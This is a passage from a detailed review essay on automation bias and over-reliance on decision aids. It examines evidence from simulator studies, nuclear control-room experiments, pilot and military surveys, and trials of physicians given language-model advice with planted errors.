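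They then ranked the same conditions by their results, and two conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares the conditions two at a time:

τ = (C − D) ÷ √(A × B)

C is the number of pairs in which the condition with more automation had the higher result, and D is the number in which it had the lower result. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B is the number that differ in their results. Tau is 1 if the result rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase. The researchers averaged the tau values across experiments, weighting each experiment equally.

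| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Experiments that fit the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine performance** | 16 | .51 | 12 |
| **Return to manual work after a breakdown** | 9 | −.34 | 5 |
| **Situation awareness** | 11 | −.29 | 5 |
| **Workload, as rated by the operators** | 12 | −.24 | 6 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. A negative value is a bad result for situation awareness and manual work but a good one for workload.

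The benefit to routine work is well supported, but the evidence for the costs is weaker, since only about half the experiments showed them. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the probability of a chance result at least as large would be about 6% for the return to manual work and 10% for situation awareness, so neither would pass the usual 5% threshold.

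Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. An aid that makes people one second slower and an aid that doubles their error rate get the same score if both differences are significant. A small experiment is likely to produce ties, which pull tau towards zero even if the automation made a real difference.

### Did the pooled experiments measure over-reliance?

How well people perform when they return to manual work is a poor measure of over-reliance, because the automation has broken down completely and there is no advice left to follow. People who struggle may have relied on the aid too much beforehand, but they may also have checked every diagnosis carefully and had less practice at the rest of the job.

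Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors, which indicate over-reliance, as measures of situation awareness. They reasoned that someone who follows wrong advice has not realised that the automation made a mistake. This is often true, but the average of −.29 for situation awareness also includes questionnaires and tests in which people are interrupted during a task and asked what is going on, so it cannot show whether more support led people to follow more wrong advice.

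The comparison with manual work causes another problem, because tau can be strongly negative when having an aid makes a difference but the amount of support does not. Suppose that, in the first capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students without an aid count as better at the nineteenth fault than all three aided groups, and the aided groups tie. Of the six pairs of conditions, three then favour less automation and three are ties. Tau is −3 ÷ √(6 × 3), or −.71, the value that the meta-analysis lists for situation awareness in that experiment.

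### From diagnosis to recommendation

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the risk rises most when an aid goes from analysing information to selecting an action. People who choose the action themselves might stay aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they have produced them themselves.

To test this, they looked separately at the six experiments in which the support crossed that boundary. The average tau for routine performance rose to .68, and the average for the return to manual work fell to −.90. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a breakdown would be serious.

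The value of −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments had a result for the return to manual work. Both came from the Berlin group and used engineering students in the capsule simulator. One of them, the study of tired students, compared only two aids. With two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or 1, so that study's value of −1 reflects a single significant difference.

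The pooled figures left out better evidence for the boundary. In the experiments by Sarter and Schroeder, Crocoll and Coury, and Rovira and colleagues, wrong advice on what to do did more harm than wrong information about the situation. All three experiments were among the six, but the meta-analysis contains no figures for them on either situation awareness or the return to manual work.

These results do not establish a general rule. The difference disappeared in Rovira's experiment when the aids were right only 60% of the time, and Manzey and colleagues found no clear difference in commission errors between people given a diagnosis and people given a recommended list of actions. Recommendations may be riskier mainly when people trust the aid and have little time to check it. The students in the capsule had enough time to open the gauges, whichever aid they used.

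Automating the last step of a task can also affect attention. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulation in which the computer found and identified a target. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they controlled the weapon release than when the whole process was automatic.

### Users of a more automated aid who checked more

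In some experiments, people did not become less involved as an aid took over more steps. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested three kinds of support for managing faults in a simulated spacecraft's atmosphere. The simplest was a computerised guide to finding faults. The next diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and the most automated also carried out the recovery plan, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In 10% of trials, the support failed completely.

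When the aids worked, operators with more automation identified faults faster and more accurately. When the aids failed, operators whose aid had given them advice slowed down more than operators whose aid had carried out the recovery plan. Lorenz and colleagues had not expected this. They concluded from the operators' information searches that people who no longer had to carry out the recovery used the time to assess the fault.

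In Berlin, by contrast, the students whose aid carried out the repair spent less time checking. Operators can use time saved on one task for checking or for something else, and their choice may depend on what other demands they face. The need to approve or veto the plan may also have affected how much they checked. If the system gave operators a fixed period in which to object, the wait could have encouraged them to look at the readings, whatever the degree of automation. Lorenz and colleagues also argued that an aid like theirs needs an interface that makes information easy to find.

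Mica Endsley's experiments also gave mixed results. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris found that a medium level of automation was best for keeping people aware of the situation and able to take over. This became popular design advice. Onnasch and colleagues later questioned it because, across the 18 experiments they analysed, they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk.

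Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a demanding control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They then gave different combinations of these functions to the computer and to their 30 participants. The results depended on which function they automated:

- Automating the carrying out of an option helped performance most in normal conditions, but made recovery harder when the automation failed.
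- Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving that job to either one.
- Automating the selection of an option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, although it improved performance only slightly.

The last result fits the proposed boundary poorly, because people were supposed to keep the step of selecting an action, but the harm to recovery came from automating the step after it. In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a tau of .60 for situation awareness and .03 for the return to manual work, so it is evidence against both predicted costs. A single ranking from less to more automation also hides the main finding, that automating different functions had different effects.

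### Do the results apply to professionals?

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that any of this applies to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In one of those four, military personnel worked on a task outside their expertise.

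| Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual work | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military personnel outside their specialty** | −.82 | no result | 0 |
| **Military personnel on active duty** | 0 | no result | 0 |
| **Air traffic controllers** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Airline pilots** | 1 | no result | no result |

These values give little support to the trade-off, but they are not strong evidence against it either. Only the study of controllers measured what happened when people had to work by hand again. The zeros may also reflect small samples, since the first study in the table had six participants and the second had three for each degree of automation. In both, performance in difficult conditions tended to be worse under the higher levels of automation, but not significantly. The 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but this difference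 could also be due to chance.

The table gives the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing study a value of 1, which describes only the benefit of correct information. Yet this is the only one of the four studies in which professionals clearly showed both sides of the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether anyone can rank real systems by their degree of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe going back to a 1998 experiment in which experts had classified six nuclear scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to confirm the classifications by measuring how often and for how long automatic controllers, safety devices and programs had been active. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

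Jamieson and Skraaning recount that several airlines had a similar difficulty with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots and later gave it up. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, and the combinations do not form a single scale. This problem is less serious for a single decision aid, since a diagnosis plus a recommended repair is plainly more support than the diagnosis alone.

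### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

The main evidence in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) is an experiment with licensed nuclear operators at Halden. The crews worked in a complete control-room simulator, using a computerised procedure system with four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. Jamieson and Skraaning report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the hypothesis. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled a failure.

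They have since described the scenario in more detail. Each crew first spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure, by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met, and the crew were supposed to close a separate block valve. The stuck valve then caused trouble twice more, during a disturbance and after an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Each crew went through four versions of this scenario, with a different valve failing each time.

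Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. They argued that testing the hypothesis would have required the system to disappear, suggest a wrong step or fail to report something critical. An aid that keeps working should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so more automation need not do harm.

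Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to argue that automation can work exactly as designed and still fail its users. For example, a faulty sensor can give the computer a false reading, and it makes little difference to a pilot which of the two is at fault.

They are right about that, but the nuclear experiment is still a poor test of over-reliance, because such a test has to show people wrong output. A procedure that stops because a valve is stuck has given no wrong advice and has not hidden the problem, so even a completely trusting crew would have had no false instruction to follow. The first part of the scenario was meant to give the crew a chance to observe the fault. The experiment tested whether crews can take over when equipment halts an automated procedure. That is close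 to what the meta-analysis called a return to manual work, but the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias.

The other objections have some force. By the second or third scenario, crews may have been expecting another stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. Wickens and colleagues also note that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning listed a tau of 0 for routine performance in their 2018 comparison, but they state in their full paper that they had no such measure.

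The finding on situation awareness depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire avoided interrupting the crews, but it seems better suited to measuring whether they understood the scenario than whether they noticed a change when it happened.

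With more automation, however, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying in the loop, and both trends were statistically strong. Jamieson and Skraaning give these ratings little weight because performance did not suffer. The operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system, but they may also have sensed a risk that the scenarios did not bring out.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that they stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no effect of the degree of automation on response time or performance. This makes it less likely that a large effect went unnoticed, at least for faults of this kind.

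Jamieson and Skraaning cite two other nuclear studies in support. In an earlier experiment on automated procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient without harming participants' awareness or their response to failures. The participants were mostly engineers, although the presentation's summary table lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the system, and there were apparently only six of them, judging by the published statistics. The other study, from 2009, used automation that could take a reactor from a cold start to half power, with operators stepping in when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases in the records where operators had lost touch with the plant, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

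These studies give good reason not to assume that the student results apply to professional crews. They do not settle whether such a crew would be more likely to follow a wrong instruction from a more automated system. Researchers could test this by planting false ticks, like those in the Halden pilot study, in procedures with different degrees of automation.

### Later tests

More recently, Tao compared three kinds of nuclear emergency procedure, from least to most automated: paper, electronic and computer-based. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. This fits the predicted trade-off but contradicts the Halden result on awareness for a similar kind of aid, so the dispute remains unsettled.

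Hall and colleagues (2023) found a less regular pattern, with some benefits from computer-based procedures that displayed the plant's readings but had no controls for operating it. Adding functions to a procedure may therefore not always improve even routine work.

In another complex control task, Balfe and colleagues found in *Impact of Automation* that workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The researchers took this as a strong case for automation, although they thought a medium level could provide much of the benefit at lower cost. Their study is a useful test of whether automation makes disruptions harder to manage, but a disruption that the automation handles correctly does not show what people do when it is wrong.

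*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025) looked at workload and trust. Both matter to operators, but neither can replace counting how many people follow a wrong step.

### When extra support is worth the risk

Even if more support increases over-reliance, it may be worth having. According to a presentation to the National Academies, designers who are worried about failures should support diagnosis rather than decisions, although this gives up some of the benefit. The choice depends on the size of the benefit and the harm, which tau does not measure.

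In the capsule experiment, students whose aid carried out the repair ordered it 7.6 seconds sooner, on average, than students whose aid only listed the actions. This saved about 137 seconds over the 18 faults that the aids diagnosed correctly. The students with the more automated aid made no more commission errors on the nineteenth fault, but the groups were so small that their true error rate could have been about 20 percentage points higher.

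If it was, the extra support would save time overall as long as each wrong repair wasted less than about 11 minutes (137 ÷ 0.2 = 685 seconds). The more automated aid would still be the better choice in the capsule, where a wrong order meant a few minutes of manual control. In a plant where the same mistake meant a day's shutdown, saving 7.6 seconds per fault would not come close to justifying the more automated aid.

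## Does experience protect people from over-reliance?

Most people in these experiments had used their decision aid for a few hours at most. A working operator may have years of practice at the job, long use of one aid, memories of that aid making mistakes, or good general knowledge of AI. These kinds of experience could affect over-reliance differently. For example, practice at the job can help a person notice wrong advice, while long use of an aid that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check its advice.

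### Practice at the job

Skilled people also follow wrong advice, as the airline pilots did when they shut down an engine that was not on fire. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

Long experience may even make some errors more likely. Among the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested, the more experienced were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had spent more years with equipment that rarely failed. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and others, however, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong computer advice about mammograms, although it made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

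Experience can also change which adviser people prefer. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), a French study, compared 37 military student pilots with 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators. Participants had five seconds to choose between two aerial images of possible targets, one from a soldier on the ground and one from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each source's accuracy as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

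| Accuracy on the labels | Students | Experienced aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier more accurate** | 76% chose the soldier | 89% chose the soldier |
| **Equal** | 60% chose the soldier | 71% chose the soldier |
| **Drone more accurate** | 63% chose the drone | 72% chose the drone |

The older, more experienced men preferred the human adviser when the labels were equal, much as the Israeli personnel did, although the researchers had expected them to favour the AI. The difference between the two groups in that condition could be due to chance. There is better evidence that the experienced aircrew chose the more accurate source more consistently, whether it was human or AI.

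The study measured preference rather than over-reliance, because both images always fitted the description of the target and so neither choice was wrong. It also cannot separate the effects of experience and age, since all the students were under 29 and all the experienced aircrew were 29 or older. The aircrew had flown real missions of this kind, so they may have preferred the soldier because they knew what such soldiers could do.

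### Five or twenty correct diagnoses

If success makes people careless, they should follow a wrong diagnosis more often after a long run of correct ones. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their second capsule experiment by dividing the 88 students into four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses over half an hour before the wrong one at the end, and the other two received 20 over two hours. One group in each pair also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

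The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks of work, so that nobody could guess when the session would end. As in the first experiment, they had also warned all the students to check every diagnosis.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier error by the aid | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| **After 5 correct diagnoses** | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| **After 20 correct diagnoses** | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
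| **Total** | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Among students who had never seen the aid fail, the error rate was 27% after five correct diagnoses and 14% after 20, so the longer run did not make the error more common. Their trust in the aid rose during the first three blocks, but they did not check significantly less as the session went on.

This is evidence against a rapid slide into carelessness, but it does not rule out a slower or smaller one. By the usual approximation, the results are compatible with the longer run having lowered the error rate by 37 percentage points or raised it by ten. Two hours is also very short compared with a career. The students had recently heard the experimenters' warning, and they knew they were being studied.

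### Seeing the aid fail

An early error by the aid made more difference than the number of correct diagnoses. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found signs of this in 2008, in the earlier capsule experiment. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Its effect on commission errors is less clear, because only about five of the 24 participants made one.

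The later experiment was large enough to compare error rates. With 44 students in each group, 20% of those who had not seen the aid fail followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. If seeing the aid fail had made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

But most of this gap comes from the students who had the shorter session. When five correct diagnoses separated the two errors, the early error seemed to protect everyone who saw it. When 20 separated them, two students in one group and three in the other followed the wrong diagnosis. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence that a single failure prevents errors for longer than half an hour. The protection may still have lasted, because a real difference could easily go undetected in such small groups.

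The evidence for a lasting effect comes mainly from how much the students checked. Of the two groups with the longer session, the one that had seen the early error made 97.4% of the checks needed to verify correct diagnoses, and the other made 92.0%. This difference lasted throughout the session. However, the group that checked more spent no longer on each diagnosis, and students in this simulator sometimes opened the right gauges without taking in what they showed.

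Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early error and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one error, but even then these students trusted the aid less than those who had never seen it fail. Their trust dropped again after the aid's second error, but by less than after the first.

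It was reasonable for the two groups to keep different levels of trust. A simple way to estimate an error rate from a short record, known as Laplace's rule of succession, is

estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) ÷ (cases seen + 2)

A student who had seen five correct diagnoses and no errors would estimate the error rate at 1/7, or 14%. A student who had also seen an error before those five would estimate it at 2/8, or 25%. After 20 correct diagnoses, the estimates would be about 5% without the early error and 9% with it. The difference would shrink but not disappear, which is roughly what happened with trust.

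The rule may also explain why it was sensible to keep checking after trust had recovered. Even an estimated error rate of 5% justifies a check that takes a few seconds if a mistake would be serious. An organisation that measured only trust might conclude that a failure no longer affected its operators when they were still checking more carefully than before it.

Experience seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they have met, since the students who saw the aid miss faults in training were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. For missed faults, Bahner and colleagues found that experience during the test worked about as well as experience in training. Students without the training, who had already been caught out by the aid's first miss in the test or had noticed it, overlooked the second missed fault in 22% of cases, compared with 18% for students who had met two such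 misses in training.

People whose aid is very accurate may first see it fail in a real emergency. Trainers can avoid this by introducing failures during training, but they have to know which failures to introduce. In the capsule experiment, the experimenters wrote the error themselves. A plant's designers can do the same for faults they have thought of, but not for kinds of error that nobody has foreseen.

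### Does a little knowledge of AI make people rely on it more?

People often have no record of a new aid's performance, so they have to judge it by what they know of AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. The idea comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

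Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, after which they learned whether they had been right. In each of ten further rounds, they saw a partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Either source was described as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

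Horowitz and Kahn then scored everyone's background in AI by combining answers to two quiz questions, exposure to the subject, programming experience and use of products such as translation apps. In their model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of switching answers after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25% further up the scale and fell to 16% for people with the highest score.

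This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. With other characteristics held constant, the model has the form

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

where b is the background score, from 0 to 1. The curve peaks at b = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the model predicts that more background in AI would mean more switching. The unadjusted averages peaked much earlier, at around the average score of 0.22. It is therefore unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little".

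The fall in switching at the top of the scale is also uncertain. Nobody had a perfect score, and the highest was 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Very few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The 25% includes people who changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one, so switching also isn't a measure of over-reliance alone. A rise in switching could mean more automation bias or less algorithm aversion, and we can't tell which from the curve.

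Horowitz and Kahn also looked at cases in which the AI's advice led people to correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of these switches were corrections when their background in AI was low, rising to nearly 70% as their background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice, although they may also have differed in many other ways.

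Skill at the task also affected how often people switched their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The low scorers had good reason to take advice, since they had just learned that they were bad at identifying aircraft.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets had military training and some education in AI, but they were students without experience as officers.

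The main comparison used the easier rounds with advice from AI, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds analysed** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Followed wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Counted as rejecting right advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| **Adjusted chance of following wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

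The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds analysed, including those with correct advice, where a commission error was impossible. The last row is closer to a usual error rate because it covers only rounds with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

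The 44.4% is likewise a share of all rounds, not just those in which the advice was right. If the advice was right in half of the rounds, the cadets rejected nearly 90% of the right advice. That is hard to believe, and the figure is probably a result of how the rounds were counted.

Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total of 516 easier rounds for the cadets seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. Chance decided whether the AI was right, so it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled the person was. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 easier rounds with advice. The AI should have contradicted the cadet in about 260 of them.

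If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures do not support this if many of the apparent rejections were really agreement.

The comparison between cadets and civilians on wrong advice is more reliable, because switching to the wrong answer was an error however the rounds were counted. The figures may even understate how well the cadets did, since they were probably right more often before the advice came and so had more right answers to abandon.

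It is less clear why the cadets did better. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, who would have scored about 50% by guessing between the two possible answers. A civilian who was guessing had little reason to reject advice from a tested system, while a cadet who could recognise the aircraft had good reason to reject wrong advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. But five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

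The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But many people used chatbots for the first time in those three years and saw them make mistakes. Civilians tested in 2025 might have been more sceptical of the AI, or more used to taking its advice.

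The groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did earned bonus points in a course for completing the survey. They may have taken the task more seriously than members of an online panel.

The study gives little reason to think that an AI course alone would have made the civilians perform like the cadets. The cadets had more background in AI, with an average score of 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly. But background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the difference between the groups.

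The cadets did pay more attention to how well tested an adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about the benefits of AI and more worried about its dangers, and on balance they did not think it was more accurate than people. These views are consistent with the cadets being better calibrated, but the descriptions in the experiment were unrelated to how often the advice was right. In real use, someone who relies on such descriptions depends on the testing being honest and relevant to the task.

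Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence by crediting the academy's training. To test the training's effect, researchers would have to give it to some cadets and not others, which the study did not do. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

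### Skills that fade over the years

People may also lose the ability to do a job unaided if an aid does it for them for years, and they need that ability to recognise wrong advice.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation normally did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015).

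Casner told Inside Science that pilots were fairly good at noticing a problem with an instrument but less good at investigating it. Dealing with wrong advice requires both abilities. A pilot needs some idea of where the aircraft is to notice that the computer is wrong about its position, and has to find out which instrument to believe when two disagree.

The pilots in the study received no wrong advice, so the link to over-reliance is an inference. The study also cannot show how fast skills fade, because it did not follow the same pilots over the years. Some of the weaknesses may have been there from the start, since Casner said that training did not really teach pilots how to plan an investigation.

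Casner and colleagues found that pilots may retain their mental skills better if they actively supervise the automation. If so, complacency could be self-reinforcing, because a pilot who stops following what the computer is doing gets less practice at working out the same things and becomes less able to check it.

The capsule experiments were far too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill. Students who had used an aid could still diagnose faults without it at the end of the day. The only sign of a loss was that students whose aid had steadied the system for them did not improve at doing this by hand as the others did. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months and years, so their experiments may underestimate them.

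The students had also learned to diagnose every fault by hand shortly before they started using the aid. An operator who last did so five years ago might check all the right gauges but no longer know how to interpret the readings.

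## Do the findings hold for advice from current AI systems?

The students in the Berlin capsule could confirm or rule out a diagnosis by opening a few gauges. People who take advice from current AI systems often have no check that conclusive. Some of these systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Others are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort images or other data.

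### How the advice differs

The capsule's aid chose from nine faults, each with known signs. A language model can answer almost any question, and its wrong answers are often as well written as its right ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible than older automated advice. The range of subjects also makes it harder for operators to calibrate their trust, because no single accuracy figure covers them all. An operator who has found a model reliable on chemistry still knows little about how reliable it is on maintenance rules.

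The operator can ask the model to justify its advice, but the justification comes from the same system. If the advice rests on a false premise, the justification may repeat that premise, just as two displays fed by the same broken sensor show the same wrong reading.

Accuracy can also change without warning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that was trained to recognise tumour cells using one collection of breast-cancer images. The experiment used 20 images from three collections. The classifier was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Developers also replace models with new versions, and experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

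Some new aids combine both approaches. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US have connected a language model to a tool that diagnoses plant faults from physical models. An operator using the system would have to consider whether the diagnosis was wrong and whether the language model had misdescribed it.

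### Control rooms, cockpits and command posts

Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how many people in these workplaces follow a deliberately wrong answer from a language model. The available studies are mostly about whether AI support is useful.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with or without an AI aid. The aid combined expert knowledge with software that had learned by trial and error. It improved performance and reduced workload. The researchers warn of possible over-reliance and reduced situation awareness, although their abstract reports that awareness increased. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar simulation with four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who received different levels of support. Adding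 a planted error to such a design would directly extend the capsule experiments.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a language-model chat with an ordinary dashboard in industrial tasks. It also measures how willing people said they were to rely on the system later, but such ratings predict errors poorly.

*LeRAAT* (2025) presents a language-model adviser for pilots, linked to a flight simulator. It draws on flight data, weather and aircraft manuals, and could, for example, suggest another airport after a system failure. Professional pilots have given it only an initial evaluation. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes interviews in which pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly but rejected having to review every recommendation. They would therefore need some way to tell which recommendations to check.

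The closest thing to a command post is the naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), which was tested with 26 players. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. The players had 30 seconds to decide. In some games, the advisers were poorly trained. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser or the wrong decision.

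Students in the capsule experiment became more careful after seeing the aid fail, but they knew which diagnosis had been wrong. An officer who learns only that an operation went badly may become wary of the wrong source. The game cannot show how much harm the poor advice did, because the poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easiest games.

### Doctors and planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

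Medical researchers have run randomised trials in which they planted errors in the AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations, but for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

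| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points. The averages include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice made the right first choice in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

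The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI advice. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline. The main finding of the older simulator studies, that people can do worse with a wrong aid than with none, therefore holds for at least some AI advice.

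*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used a similar design with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, but gave both groups the errors because it was testing a remedy.

Doctors can also benefit too little from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. The people who judged coloured dots with a 93% accurate aid also benefited too little from its advice.

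Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases, which leave out the patient and the doctor's other work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which a computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about whether they followed wrong advice, because doctors and the chatbot may usually have agreed for good reasons, and a few serious errors could go unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

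### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Rosbach and colleagues used a classifier that made its own mistakes, so they did not need to plant any. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. They first worked on their own, and two weeks later they repeated the task with the classifier's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, a countdown limited them to ten seconds.

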